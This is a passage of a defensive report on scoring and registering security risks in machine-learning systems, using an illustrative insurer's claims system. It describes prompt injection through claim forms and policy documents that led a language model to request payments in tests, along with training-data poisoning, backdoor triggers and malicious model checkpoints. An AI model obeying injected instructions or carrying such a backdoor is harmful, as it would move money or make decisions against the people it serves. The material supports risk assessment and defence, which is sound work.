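The sum is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. If the analyst counts the attack as local because the file does its damage on the engineer's machine, the first value falls to 0.55 and the score to 7.8.

The CVSS base score measures the severity of a flaw, not the risk it poses to a particular company, so it is the same for every company that runs an affected version. A team that copies only the base score leaves out CVSS's optional metrics for known exploitation and local conditions.

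CVSS suits software flaws because a flaw exists in certain versions and a patch removes it. Poisoned training data may exist in only one company's dataset, with no affected version for others to look up. No vendor can issue a patch for it, so the company has to find the bad examples and retrain. Evasion is even less like a software flaw, because some altered input will fool almost any image classifier. Training can make such inputs harder to find but rarely eliminates them. An evasion attack might work on 30% of photographs or on 90%, but the CVSS base score has no field for a success rate.

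### How FRAME scores an attack

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) argue that established methods, including one based on CVSS, miss weaknesses specific to machine learning. Their method combines information about the system, the requirements of each attack and published success rates.

The information about the system comes from a questionnaire with 33 questions. Eighteen are about conditions that help or hinder an attack, such as how easily the attacker can alter the training data and how often the company retrains. Eleven ask how severe particular harms would be, such as a copied model or a slower service. The other four cover the model's architecture, task, data and field of use.

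Someone who knows the system answers questions, considering one type of attacker at a time, such as a customer or an employee. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, so this person does not need to know about attacks on machine learning. FRAME then converts the answers about conditions and harms into numbers between 0 and 1.

The list has more than 70 attack variants, which differ in the attacker's aim, what the attacker knows about the model and what feedback the attacker receives. A table links each variant to the conditions it depends on and the harms it causes. Evasion by trial and error, for example, depends partly on whether the attacker can submit inputs and see the model's decisions.

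Shapira and colleagues took the success rates from papers published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals, which they found through Google Scholar. ChatGPT-4o extracted the type of attack, the target model and the success rate from each paper. The researchers checked 50 records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average, so some of the success rates may well be wrong. The evidence is also uneven, since computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and attacks that aim to produce wrong outputs account for over 80% of the records. Only 4% of the records concern availability.

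FRAME calculates an attack's score in five steps:

1. **Feasibility.** It multiplies the scores of all the conditions the attack depends on. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as an uploaded image, and physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign. The result for each mode is *F*.
2. **Rescaling.** It converts *F* to a number from 0 to 1 with the formula *N* = (log(*F* + ε) − min) / (max − min). Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(*F* + ε) among all the attacks in that mode, and ε is a tiny number that avoids the logarithm of zero.
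3. **Success rate.** It looks for published attacks that match both the attack and the system. If there are none, it loosens the criteria in stages and takes a weighted average, *R* = Σ*wᵢBᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*. *Bᵢ* is the average success rate at stage *i*, and the weight *wᵢ* is larger for closer matches.
4. **Likelihood.** It multiplies *N* by *R* for each mode, then combines the modes as *L* = 1 − (1 − *L*digital)(1 − *L*physical).
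5. **Risk score.** It multiplies *L* by 10 and by an impact value *I*, which is meant to rise with the number and severity of the harms. The maximum score is 10.

Suppose the digital form of an attack has a rescaled feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.9, which gives a likelihood of 0.72. The physical form has a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.4, which gives 0.20. The combined likelihood is 1 − 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.776. With an impact value of 0.7, the risk score is about 5.4.

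FRAME also sets an attack's score to zero if the attack requires the model's confidence scores but the attacker can see only the model's final decisions. It does the same if the attack requires full knowledge of the model and the attacker has neither that knowledge nor full access to the model's workings.

The rescaling step can hide a drop in feasibility. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. If ε is negligible, FRAME rescales them to 1, 0.5 and 0. If a new control then halves all three feasibilities, the rescaled values stay the same, so the company sees no improvement. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking attacks on one system than for measuring progress or comparing systems. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a company with several models could merge the ranked attacks for each model into one list. This is risky, because a 6 for one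 model need not mean the same as a 6 for another.

### How well FRAME's rankings held up

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems from different organisations. The table covers five of them and omits one that classified products by relevance. The last column shows how accurate a group of three experts judged the whole ranking to be.

| System | Attacker | Highest-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating out of 10 |
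|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion by trial and error | 5.98 | 9 |
| Malware filter for e-mail | An outside sender | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Malicious devices on the network | Backdoor through retraining data | 7.00 | 10 |
| Choice of product photographs | A seller | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 8 |
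| Control of satellite beams | Infected user devices | Evasion by trial and error | 7.39 | 10 |

The experts gave an average rating of 9 out of 10 across all six systems. They also rated the individual scores of the top five attacks at 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance. Developers and researchers who worked on the systems generally agreed that FRAME had found the most serious risks.

These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and people tend to accept plausible lists that they would not have produced themselves. A stronger test would be to have the experts rank the attacks first and then compare their ranking with FRAME's. The developers were not independent judges either, because their answers about severity had helped determine the scores. The study also did not compare FRAME with a simpler method, so its complicated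 formula may add little to a careful rating of likelihood and impact.

The experts recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since a monitoring system might notice an attacker who sends thousands.

FRAME can also rescore an attack after the company adds a defence. For the product reviews, Shapira and colleagues considered retraining the model on manipulated examples. They multiplied the attack's original score by its success rate after retraining, about 30%, which lowered the score for evasion by trial and error from 5.98 to 1.80. Attacks that slow the system down then ranked highest.

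This calculation probably overstates the benefit, because the original score already includes a success rate. If retraining reduced an attack's success rate from 80% to 30%, the likelihood would fall to 37.5% of its former value. A score of 6.0 would then become about 2.3, but FRAME's method gives 1.8.

### CORTEX, a score in layers

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, cover AI failures more broadly, including those that involve no attacker. They sort failures into 29 groups and calculate a score in five layers:

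1. Likelihood times impact, with a non-linear adjustment that reflects aversion to severe losses.
2. The context and the relevant regulation, such as the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act.
3. Technical exposure, including attacks, poor traceability and drift (a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance).
4. The conditions of deployment and the residual risk.
5. A simulation that repeats the calculation with varying inputs, to show how uncertain the score is and how bad the worst cases could be.

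The simulation addresses a weakness of fixed scores, which don't show how much a threat's score could vary. Two threats may both average 5, but one may stay between 4 and 6 while the other occasionally reaches 10. A team could reasonably deal with the second threat first.

The groups of failures come from over 1,200 incidents in public collections such as the AI Incident Database. This is good evidence that such failures occur, although the collections contain only reported incidents. Incident records are less helpful for setting the weights of the layers. They can show that a chatbot leaked personal data, but not how much regulation should count compared with technical exposure. That depends partly on what an organisation cares about, and CORTEX lets users tune the weights. A team that does so should record its reasons, since changing the weights can reorder the list even if no threat has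 changed.

### From ATLAS threats to controls: SAFE-AI

A ranked list shows a team which threats to address first, but not how to address them. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, April 2025), links threats in ATLAS to security controls in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use. It identifies 100 controls that need particular attention in systems with AI.

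SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure and networks), the AI platform (software), the models and the data. For each threat, a table lists the relevant controls under each element and describes the residual risk. These three rows are simplified from that table.

| Threat | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (AML.T0020) | Boundary protection (SC-07), protection of data in transit (SC-08), limits on actions without a login (AC-14), least functionality (CM-07), monitoring (SI-04), input validation (SI-10) | The trusted data against which a team checks new data may be incomplete or unrepresentative |
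| Evasion (AML.T0015) | Monitoring of accounts for unusual use (AC-02-12), detection of unsanctioned information (AC-04-15), input validation (SI-10) | Carefully designed inputs are difficult to prevent |
| Excessive agency (AML.T0053 and others) | Separation of duties (AC-05), least privilege (AC-06), least functionality (CM-07) | Nobody can easily foresee every way in which a model's powers might cause trouble |

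The team can enter the controls in the treatment column of a risk register once it has turned them into specific actions. For the insurer's payment tool, "least privilege" could mean that the language model may prepare a payment but not send it. "Least functionality" could mean removing any function that claims do not require. Kressel and colleagues also recommend human approval of the model's actions, so a handler would release each payment. The team can use the last column as a first draft of the residual risk.

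SAFE-AI adds guidance to three of the seven steps in NIST's Risk Management Framework, a process for federal systems. In the Prepare step, an organisation finds AI specialists and reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate. In the Select step, it chooses controls and records them in the system's security plan. In the Assess step, an assessor checks whether the controls are in place.

Kressel and colleagues provide interview questions for this last step, along with model answers with blanks. For least privilege, for example, the assessor asks what permissions each plugin has and how the organisation prevents excessive ones. The answer gives the register some evidence that a control exists, which is better than an entry that just reads "mitigated".

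The insurer needs to check the table's controls against the actual threat. Most of the controls for data poisoning keep intruders away from the data, but the fraud ring submits its photographs through the normal claims process. Convincing photographs would probably pass input validation too, so the insurer would have to add its own control, such as a second review of approved claims before they enter the training set.

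The evasion row lists no controls under the model, even though adversarial training could make the model more resistant. The row also mentions an "IRS gatekeeper", so part of the table probably came from work on a tax agency's system. SAFE-AI predates the agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025, so a team with an agent should look for newer threats separately.

### Should each threat have a single score?

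The main objection to a single score is that two deployments of the same model can rightly rank its threats differently. Suppose a hospital and an online shop both fine-tune the same image model. The hospital may worry most about an attacker recovering patients' scans from the model. The shop's training photographs are already public, so it may worry more about sellers manipulating their pictures to make their products rank higher.

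FRAME's results differ between systems in a similar way. An attack that reconstructs training data was among the top five for the e-mail filter, because e-mails are sensitive and the company has to comply with privacy rules. It was not in the top five for the other four systems in the table above.

Scoring each deployment separately solves this problem, but a single number still leaves out useful information. A score of 5 could describe a frequent nuisance or a rare disaster, and a company might automate its response to the first but insure against the second. Readers also can't tell from the score whether it is based on good data or a guess.

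Scoring helps a team with limited time decide which threats to address first. Muhammad and colleagues argue that without numbers, people are left wondering whether a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than drift in a recommendation system. Shapira and colleagues similarly object that NIST's guidance on attacks leaves owners to set priorities themselves. A team that doesn't score threats will still address some before others, perhaps because a manager complained, and nobody will be able to check its reasons.

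This reply is convincing as long as the team uses the score to sort threats within one deployment, but it is much weaker as an argument for comparing deployments or giving a model a permanent score. Even within one deployment, the team need not work in score order. A one-hour fix for a moderate risk may sensibly come before a six-month project for a larger one. A control that reduces several risks may also deserve priority, even if none of them has the highest score. Least privilege, for instance, appears in SAFE-AI's rows for stolen models, insider threats, prompt injection and excessive agency. If the register keeps likelihood, impact and the reasons for each rating in separate columns, the team can change the order without losing track of why.

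## What does a finished register look like, and when must it change?

The insurer's claims system has six components and OWASP's machine learning list has ten categories, so the team starts the register with 60 component-category pairs. The claims system and all the counts, scores and controls in this example are illustrative.

### From 60 pairs to 14 rows

The team first looks up each component by type and keeps a category only if OWASP's entry describes an attack on that type. It lists data poisoning and model skewing only under the training set, so that the same attack doesn't appear twice. This leaves 20 candidate threats.

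For each attack, the team then checks whether an attacker can get the required access, whether the system meets the attack's other preconditions, and whether a control already blocks it.

| Component | Categories after lookup | Dropped after the questions | Threats left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, with its checkpoint | ML01, ML03, ML04, ML05, ML06, ML07, ML09, ML10 | ML03, ML04, ML09, ML10 | 4 |
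| PyTorch | ML06 | None | 1 |
| Training set | ML02, ML06, ML08 | ML06 | 2 |
| Language model | ML01, ML03, ML04, ML05, ML06, ML07, ML09, ML10 | ML03, ML04, ML05, ML07, ML09 | 3 |
| Policy documents | None | – | 0 |
| Payment tool | None | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **10** | **10** |

The access question removes two pairs, model inversion (ML03) and membership inference (ML04) against the classifier. MITRE describes inversion as exploiting the confidence scores a model returns, and some membership attacks also use those scores. Claimants never see the scores and learn only whether a handler paid the claim. Handlers see the scores, but they can open the original photographs anyway.

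Five more pairs fail because the attack lacks a precondition. The training set has no outside supplier to compromise (ML06). The other four pairs concern the language model. The provider has never trained it on the insurer's records, so an attacker cannot recover them from the model (ML03 and ML04). The insurer has no copy of the weights to steal (ML05), and it does not fine-tune the model (ML07).

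Existing controls block the last three. Encrypted connections stop an outsider from changing either model's output on its way to the next program (ML09, twice). The insurer also signs a hash of the classifier's weights and checks it whenever the program starts, which would reveal an edited file (ML10).

An unknown answer should count as a yes. The insurer cannot see whether someone has compromised the language model at the provider, so ML06 and ML10 both stay in the register. They share one row because the insurer could not tell the two attacks apart and would respond to both the same way.

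The policy documents and the payment tool have no threats at this point, which is plainly wrong. The team therefore goes through OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications:

- **Prompt injection** gives a better name to the ML01 row for the language model, where the attacker plants an instruction in a claim form. It also adds a row for instructions in policy documents.
- **Excessive agency** adds a row for the payment tool.
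- **Sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation** each add a row for the language model.
- **Supply chain risks, poisoning, vector weaknesses and improper output handling** repeat threats that already have rows.
- **Hidden context exposure** drops out, because the model's standing instructions contain nothing secret.

The list adds five threats to the ten, and the merged row brings the total to 14. The team should keep the pairs it dropped, with the reason for each. If someone switches off the hash check, ML10 becomes a threat to the classifier again, and the team may not notice unless the register shows what the check was blocking.

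### Eight finished rows

The rows below use version 0.3 of OWASP's machine learning draft, its 2026 list for language models, and the July 2026 release of ATLAS. The first half of the register identifies each threat and scores it by the expected loss per year before treatment.

| Row | Component and version | Threat | OWASP category | ATLAS technique | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
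| 1 | Checkpoint `damage-base@7c1e04b`, which PyTorch 2.6.0 loads | Commands hidden in the file run on loading and copy claim records | ML06 | AML.T0018.002 Embed Malware; AML.T0011.000 Unsafe AI Artifacts | Realized; the inventory shows a vulnerable PyTorch | 2% × $3,000,000 = $60,000 |
| 2 | PyTorch 2.6.0 and its dependencies | An attacker replaces a library that PyTorch needs | ML06 | AML.T0010.001 AI Software | Realized, including against PyTorch in 2022 | 1% × $3,000,000 = $30,000 |
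| 3 | Language model, version unknown, last tested 1 October 2026 | An instruction in a claim form triggers a payment | Prompt injection | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | 4 of 200 test forms produced a payment request | 10% × $250,000 = $25,000 |
| 4 | Training set, copy of 1 September 2026 | A fraud ring's approved claims teach the classifier that staged damage is genuine | ML08 | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Realized elsewhere; nobody reviews approved claims here | 5% × $400,000 = $20,000 |
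| 5 | Classifier, release 4 | A claimant edits a photograph until the classifier finds damage | ML01 | AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Realized elsewhere; no test on this classifier | 30% × $60,000 = $18,000 |
| 6 | Payment tool 1.3 | The model pays a claim by mistake, with no attacker involved | Excessive agency | None | The tool's permissions allow it | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 |
| 7 | Policy documents, last checked 1 October 2026 | A false broker submits a document with an instruction to pay | Prompt injection | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | Nobody checks new documents | 3% × $250,000 = $7,500 |
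| 8 | Checkpoint `damage-base@7c1e04b` | A backdoor makes the classifier accept any damage when it sees a certain sticker | ML07 | AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Demonstrated elsewhere; nothing known about this file | 0.1% to 5% × $800,000 = $800 to $40,000 |

The second half records what the insurer has decided to do.

| Row | Owner | Treatment | Residual risk | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
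| 1 | Platform team | Upgrade to PyTorch 2.10.0 or later; load files on an isolated machine without claim records | An unknown flaw in the loader: $6,000 | New checkpoint; new PyTorch version; new CVE for the loader |
| 2 | Platform team | Install only packages whose hashes are on an approved list | A package that was already malicious when the team approved it: $10,000 | Any change to the dependencies |
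| 3 | Claims software team | A handler releases every payment | A handler releases a false payment: $5,000 | Changed test results; a new tool or permission |
| 4 | Claims department | A second handler reviews a sample of approved claims before they enter training | Staged photographs that convince both handlers: $12,000 | New claims enter the training set |
| 5 | Data science team | Train the classifier on altered photographs | New kinds of alteration: $9,000 | New classifier release |
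| 6 | Claims software team | A handler releases every payment | As in row 3: $1,000 | Changed test results; a change to the tool's limits or permissions |
| 7 | Document team | Accept documents only from verified brokers; a handler releases every payment | Someone steals a broker's account: $1,000 | Changed test results; a new source of documents |
| 8 | Data science team | Test the classifier on undamaged cars with stickers and other patterns | No estimate, because the tests cover only the patterns the team thinks of | New checkpoint; a report about the publisher |

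Checking identifiers against the ATLAS data file prevents some mistakes. MITRE labels AML.T0015 for predictive AI only, so rows 3 and 7 need AML.T0051 instead, even though AML.T0015 seems to fit any manipulated input. AML.T0020 suits row 4 better than its name suggests, because its definition includes manipulating "feedback and data-collection processes", which is how the fraud ring gets its photographs into training. Row 6 has no technique because it has no attacker, and the team should leave the cell empty rather than pick a similar technique.

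The evidence column combines ATLAS's grades, which show whether a technique has worked somewhere, with evidence about this insurer. Row 5 has the highest grade, yet the insurer doesn't know how easily someone could fool its own classifier.

The team shouldn't simply work down the scores, because one control can reduce several risks. Rows 3, 6 and 7 rank third, sixth and seventh on their single estimates, but their combined expected loss of $42,500 would rank second. Having a handler release every payment would remove most of that loss.

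### A row with good evidence

Row 1 has the best support of the eight rows. The inventory lists PyTorch 2.6.0, and the CVE record covers every version before 2.10.0. The insurer can open the repository and confirm that the checkpoint is a pickle file. MITRE names this format as unsafe in its entry for Embed Malware, a technique it grades as Realized.

The cost is a rough estimate that someone else could check. If the server holds 20,000 claim records and the insurer expects to spend $150 per record on letters, legal advice and compensation after a theft, the estimated cost is $3,000,000.

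The 2% has much weaker support. It is the team's guess at how often an insurer like this one would load a malicious file in a year, and no public record gives that rate. If the true figure were 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $15,000 and the row would drop from first to fifth among the rows with single estimates. The insurer would still upgrade PyTorch, though, since an upgrade probably takes a few days at most. When a treatment takes so little time, the team has little reason to spend a week refining the probability.

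### A row that rests on judgement

The backdoor in row 8 concerns the same file, but the team has almost no evidence for judging it. MITRE grades both Poison AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger, the step in which the attacker shows the model the sticker, as Demonstrated. The attack is therefore realistic, but the grades contain no information about this publisher.

Suppose one analyst puts the probability at 0.1% a year, because the publisher is well known and has no obvious motive. Another says 5%, because anyone who stole the publisher's password could have replaced the file. The row comes last at 0.1% and would rank just below row 1 at 5%. An average would hide the disagreement, so the register keeps both figures and the reasons for them.

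More discussion is unlikely to narrow the range. Testing helps a little, but a classifier that ignores 500 kinds of sticker may still react to another one. The insurer's time is better spent on the $800,000 figure, which is based on the assumption that handlers usually accept the classifier's result without looking at the photograph. The insurer can measure how often they look. If they looked at every photograph, they would notice that the car has no damage, and the backdoor would be worth much less to an attacker.

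### The Deployer AI Risk Register

An insurer can start from an existing register such as the Deployer AI Risk Register (DARR), an open catalogue for organisations that use AI systems. *Open-source AI security risk register mapped to MITRE ATLAS, OWASP LLM/Agentic Apps*, by DARR's author, Typical-Look-1331, describes 82 risks in seven families. The security part has 61 more specific risks, each based on ATLAS. Crosswalks link the entries to OWASP's lists for language models and agents, two NIST documents, Cisco's and IBM's catalogues, two ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. The licence, CC BY 4.0, lets anyone copy and adapt the register if they credit it.

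DARR is a register only in a loose sense. Its entries describe risks that many deployers share, so they cannot contain the facts that make a row useful to one company. For each entry it adopts, the insurer would still have to add:

- the component and version that the risk applies to;
- whether an attacker has the necessary access;
- the controls already in place;
- a probability and a cost;
- an owner, a treatment and a review trigger.

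AI Risk KB, another open catalogue, also states that it is meant for use alongside an organisation's own risk assessments, not as a replacement for them.

Pairing DARR's 61 security risks with the insurer's six components would give 366 pairs, about six times as many as the team started with. DARR is probably more useful as a check at the end, when the team could look through the 61 entries for any that have neither a row nor a recorded reason for omission. The crosswalks the author lists do not include OWASP's machine learning list, so the insurer would have to compare the classifier's rows through their ATLAS identifiers.

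### Replacing the checkpoint

If the insurer downloads a newer revision of the checkpoint and fine-tunes it on the same training set, rows 1 and 8 reopen because they describe a file the insurer no longer uses. Row 5 also reopens because the new classifier may misread different photographs. Row 4 stays closed because the training data is the same.

A program can find these three rows by comparing the register with the inventory and flagging for review any row whose component version no longer appears there. If the list of dropped pairs also records versions, the program will catch the ML10 pair, which the team dropped because of the signed hash. The old signature does not match the new weights, so the pair is open until someone signs the new file.

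The review can lower a score as well as raise it. If the publisher has moved to a file format that cannot contain commands, the threat in row 1 becomes much less likely, but the threat in row 8 does not, because a backdoor in the weights can survive the change.

### A change that nobody announces

The comparison fails for the language model because the provider can update it and keep the name, which leaves the inventory unchanged, so no row reopens. A trigger that depends on notice from the provider won't fire if the provider sends none.

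The insurer can instead repeat a test at regular intervals. In row 3, the model turned 4 of 200 test forms (2%) into payment requests. If a later run gives 14 (7%), the model or something around it has probably changed, because chance would rarely produce such a large difference. A run of 20 forms would be too small to show such a change. Even if a run of 200 had no failures, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, and real attackers may write better instructions than the testers did.

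A changed result reopens rows 3, 6 and 7 and the rows on disclosure, cost and misinformation, but not the classifier's rows. The scores in the reopened rows depend on how the old model behaved.

Not every treatment has to change when a hosted model is updated. A handler who must release each payment can stop a false one whichever model requested it. But a control that relies on the model, such as a standing instruction to ignore commands in claim forms, may stop working. This is a good reason to prefer controls outside the model, especially for a tool that moves money.

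### A new version of ATLAS

A new taxonomy version changes the register's labels even if the insurer's system stays the same. This would happen if the team wrote its rows against an older ATLAS release and then adopted the July 2026 release.

Row 4 needs only a new name. MITRE now calls AML.T0020 "Training Data Poisoning", but other entries in the same file still refer to it as "Poison Training Data". A program could therefore fail if it matched rows by name instead of by identifier.

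Row 1 needs more thought. MITRE's Unsafe AI Artifacts entry, last changed on 31 July 2026, covers configuration files and pre-processing logic that come with a model. It includes attacks that exploit no software flaw, which the insurer's PyTorch upgrade would not stop. The team should check whether the classifier also runs any code or settings from the checkpoint's repository, and add a row if it does.

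The July file also contains a technique created on the same day, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). Without changing the model's weights, the attacker changes the template that turns a user's request into the text a language model receives. This template can come inside a downloaded model file. The insurer reaches its language model through an API, so the team can record the technique as not applicable. The team would have to reconsider if the insurer replaced the hosted model with a downloaded one.

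To decide which rows to reopen, comparing the text of ATLAS technique definitions with the text used at the last review would be more reliable than checking modification dates. Most entries in the July file have the modification date 27 May 2026, including many that MITRE wrote in 2021, which suggests a bulk edit. Reopening every row whose technique has a newer date would therefore produce many false alarms.

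### How ATT&CK split Defense Evasion

The clearest example of a taxonomy change that disrupts existing records comes from ATT&CK. Until April 2026, it had a tactic called Defense Evasion (TA0005) for everything an attacker does to avoid detection. It was a large category, with 44 techniques in version 16.1 compared with 31 under Discovery, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group.

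Version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, divided the tactic in two. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that MITRE did this because a tactic is supposed to be an attacker's goal, whereas attackers avoid detection throughout an attack. The new tactics are Stealth, which covers hiding from defences that still work, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking them.

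MITRE gave the old identifier to Stealth. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of Elastic's security software, describes the main changes.

| Before version 19 | From version 19 |
|---|---|
| TA0005 Defense Evasion | TA0005 Stealth, TA0112 Defense Impairment or, for a few techniques, another tactic |
| T1562 Impair Defenses, T1562.001 and T1562.006 | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools |
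| The other sub-techniques of T1562 | New identifiers under Defense Impairment |

Suppose the insurer also records ATT&CK identifiers for the ordinary parts of an attack. In row 1, the hidden commands switch off the server's malware scanner before they copy the records, so the team had entered TA0005 and T1562.001. In row 2, the malicious library is disguised as a genuine one, so the team had entered TA0005 there too.

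After the split, row 1 belongs under TA0112 and T1685. Row 2 stays under TA0005, which is renamed Stealth. A program cannot choose the new tactic from the old identifier, because both rows had the same one. Someone has to read each row and decide whether the attacker hides from a defence or disables it. Elastic updates the rules it supplies but likewise asks customers to remap their own by hand.

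If nobody does this, row 1 still looks valid. TA0005 exists in the current catalogue, so a program that looks it up will display "Stealth" beside an attack that disables a malware scanner. If the identifier had been removed, the lookup would have produced an error. MITRE's *Stealth* excludes such attacks, since it covers concealment "without modifying security controls". ATLAS's own link from Defense Evasion to TA0005 has the same problem, because it now leads to a narrower tactic.

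Elastic's software stores a copy of the tactic with every alert, so a search for TA0005 can return old alerts about Defense Evasion together with new ones about Stealth. A register that keeps its closed rows would mix the two meanings in the same way. A manager who counted TA0005 rows from year to year might conclude that hidden attacks had fallen when only the definition had changed.

### Recording the version

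A row that cites "ATT&CK 18.1, T1562.001" avoids this confusion. Anyone can look up what the identifier meant at the time, and a program can list the rows that still use an old version. Neither the identifier nor the name is enough alone, because MITRE may reuse the identifier or change the name. Rows that cite OWASP's machine learning list need a version for the same reason.

The ATT&CK release notes help limit the work. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes, sorted by type. If MITRE has revoked a technique, another entry replaces it, and the team can follow the link to the replacement. If MITRE has deprecated a technique, nothing replaces it, and a person has to decide what to do with the row. The team can usually ignore patches, which correct things like spelling mistakes and URLs.

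Deprecated entries can return, so the team should archive their rows instead of deleting them. Version 20, which replaced version 19 on 13 October 2026, restored a mobile-phone attack technique that had last appeared in version 11, which dates from 2022 according to MITRE's *Version History*.

ATT&CK gets a new major version about twice a year. Listed updates to MITRE ATLAS were up to seven months apart through October 2025, but MITRE had moved ATLAS to monthly releases by April 2026. A small team could reasonably adopt ATLAS releases once a quarter, and check sooner if MITRE publishes an incident at a similar company. The team could leave closed rows on the older version, much as Elastic's instructions allow for rules that a customer deliberately leaves on an earlier version.

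After the ATT&CK split, the insurer should correct the identifiers in rows 1 and 2 but leave their scores alone, because a new label does not make an attack more likely or more expensive. A score should change only if a new version of a taxonomy describes something the team had not considered, as the ATLAS entry on unsafe artifacts might for row 1.

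## How well can software link a component to known vulnerabilities and attack techniques?

The insurer's team matched its components to threats largely by hand. A program could do part of this work by following links between public catalogues. It would go from an inventory entry to a CVE, then to a class of weakness in CWE, then to an attack pattern in CAPEC, and finally to an ATT&CK technique. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is a MITRE catalogue of typical ways to exploit weaknesses.

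| Link | Main source of error |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry to CVE | The database uses another name or version, or the program never runs the flawed code |
| CVE to CWE | The class is much more general than the flaw |
| CWE to CAPEC | One class can lead to dozens of patterns |
| CAPEC to ATT&CK | A technique that fits the pattern may have nothing to do with the CVE |

### Finding the right CVE

A vulnerability scanner looks up the names and versions in an inventory, and small differences in spelling can prevent a match. PyTorch's package name is "torch", so a search for one name misses records under the other unless the database links them. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) compared two SBOM generators, Trivy and Syft, in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*. Trivy changed "typing_extensions" to "typing-extensions", while Syft kept the original. For some Ruby packages,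 Syft also added the processor type to the version number.

Larger errors arise when a project's files don't state exact versions. The requirements file of gym, a Python library from OpenAI, lists 15 packages, and both generators found only the 5 with an exact version. Zhou and colleagues then created a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. Both generators found the same 32 packages from this file. If the insurer's requirements file contains `torch>=2.0`, tools that behave this way would leave PyTorch out, and nobody would get an alert about CVE-2026-24747.

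Indirect dependencies matter because they can hide serious flaws. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 that was hidden in the dependencies of more than 10 million software projects.

When Zhou and colleagues used existing lock files, Syft and Trivy produced identical lists for every repository they tested. Other comparisons found much less agreement. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports no more than 25% consistency between the generators gh-sbom and sbom-tool, although it compares more than names and versions. Lock files probably remove much of the disagreement, but an old project may not have one. An attempt to create them automatically worked for only 42 of 220 Python projects, mostly because Python has several competing build systems.

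Zhou and colleagues also report 100% accuracy, but they treated the lock file as the correct answer. The result therefore shows that the generators can read the file, but not that the file lists everything on the machine. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, 51% of which had at least one manually installed package. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations.

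Scanners can disagree even when given the same inventory. In *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), the best-matched pair of container scanners, Grype and Trivy, agreed on no more than 70% of results from the same SBOM. Zhou and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the same two scanners. The results may differ because container images also include operating system packages, whereas their lock files each covered one programming language.

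A scanner may also find nothing because it has failed. Rosso, Brighente and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, gave seven scanners 16 specially written SBOMs, and several failed on valid files without an error message. The insurer could check for this by scanning a test inventory that lists PyTorch 2.6.0. If the scanner doesn't report CVE-2026-24747, an empty result for the real system is weak evidence that it has no known vulnerabilities.

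### Flawed code that never runs

A correct match on name and version can still be a false alarm, because a program may use a library without ever running the flawed part. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts from 16 projects by hand and found that 92.0% were false. The nine they confirmed came from four projects. In one Ruby project, the scanners reported ten flaws, mostly related to web attacks, in a large library, but the project never loaded the affected modules.

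The insurer's alert about CVE-2026-24747 is relevant because the flaw is in the code that loads checkpoints, and the insurer loads them. An alert about PyTorch's tools for training on several machines would be false if the insurer trains on only one.

A reachability check filters out such alerts by testing whether the program can call the flawed function. When Zhou and colleagues checked function use, 42 of the 113 alerts remained, including all nine real ones. They report that this removed 61.9% of false alerts, but their counts give 71 of 104, or 68%. Of the 42 remaining alerts, 33 were false.

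Most vulnerability records don't identify the flawed function in machine-readable form. Go's vulnerability database does, so Zhou and colleagues could check 12 Go projects automatically, which cut 121 alerts to 31. They count the other 90 as false alarms but don't report checking them by hand.

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check on a small scale. It has 75 cases, each pairing a popular open-source project with a CVE in one of its dependencies. Experts judged the project affected in 22 cases and not affected in 53 (70.7%), 38 of them because the project could not reach the flawed code. About 17 of OSV-Scanner's 62 alerts were right (a precision of 27.4%), and it missed five affected cases. Trivy, another scanner, had a precision of 26.0% and missed nine.

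On the 30 Go cases, OSV-Scanner's reachability check removed 8 of 29 alerts, of which seven were false and one was real. Precision rose only from 24.1% to 28.6%, which is far less encouraging than Zhou and colleagues' result. A function may appear reachable even though no realistic input would trigger the flaw.

The opposite mistake, marking reachable code as unreachable, is more dangerous because people then stop looking at the alert. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested for this mistake by running two Python programs. The analysis tool Joern had marked 123 functions in one program as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In the other program, 19 of the 24 functions it had marked as unreachable ran.

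Joern missed these functions mainly because Python can call code indirectly. A program may keep a list of classes and create an object from each, or run a function whenever a property is read, without an ordinary call in the code. When Joern misses one call, it also misses any functions that can be reached only through that call. In the first program, adding four missing calls made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

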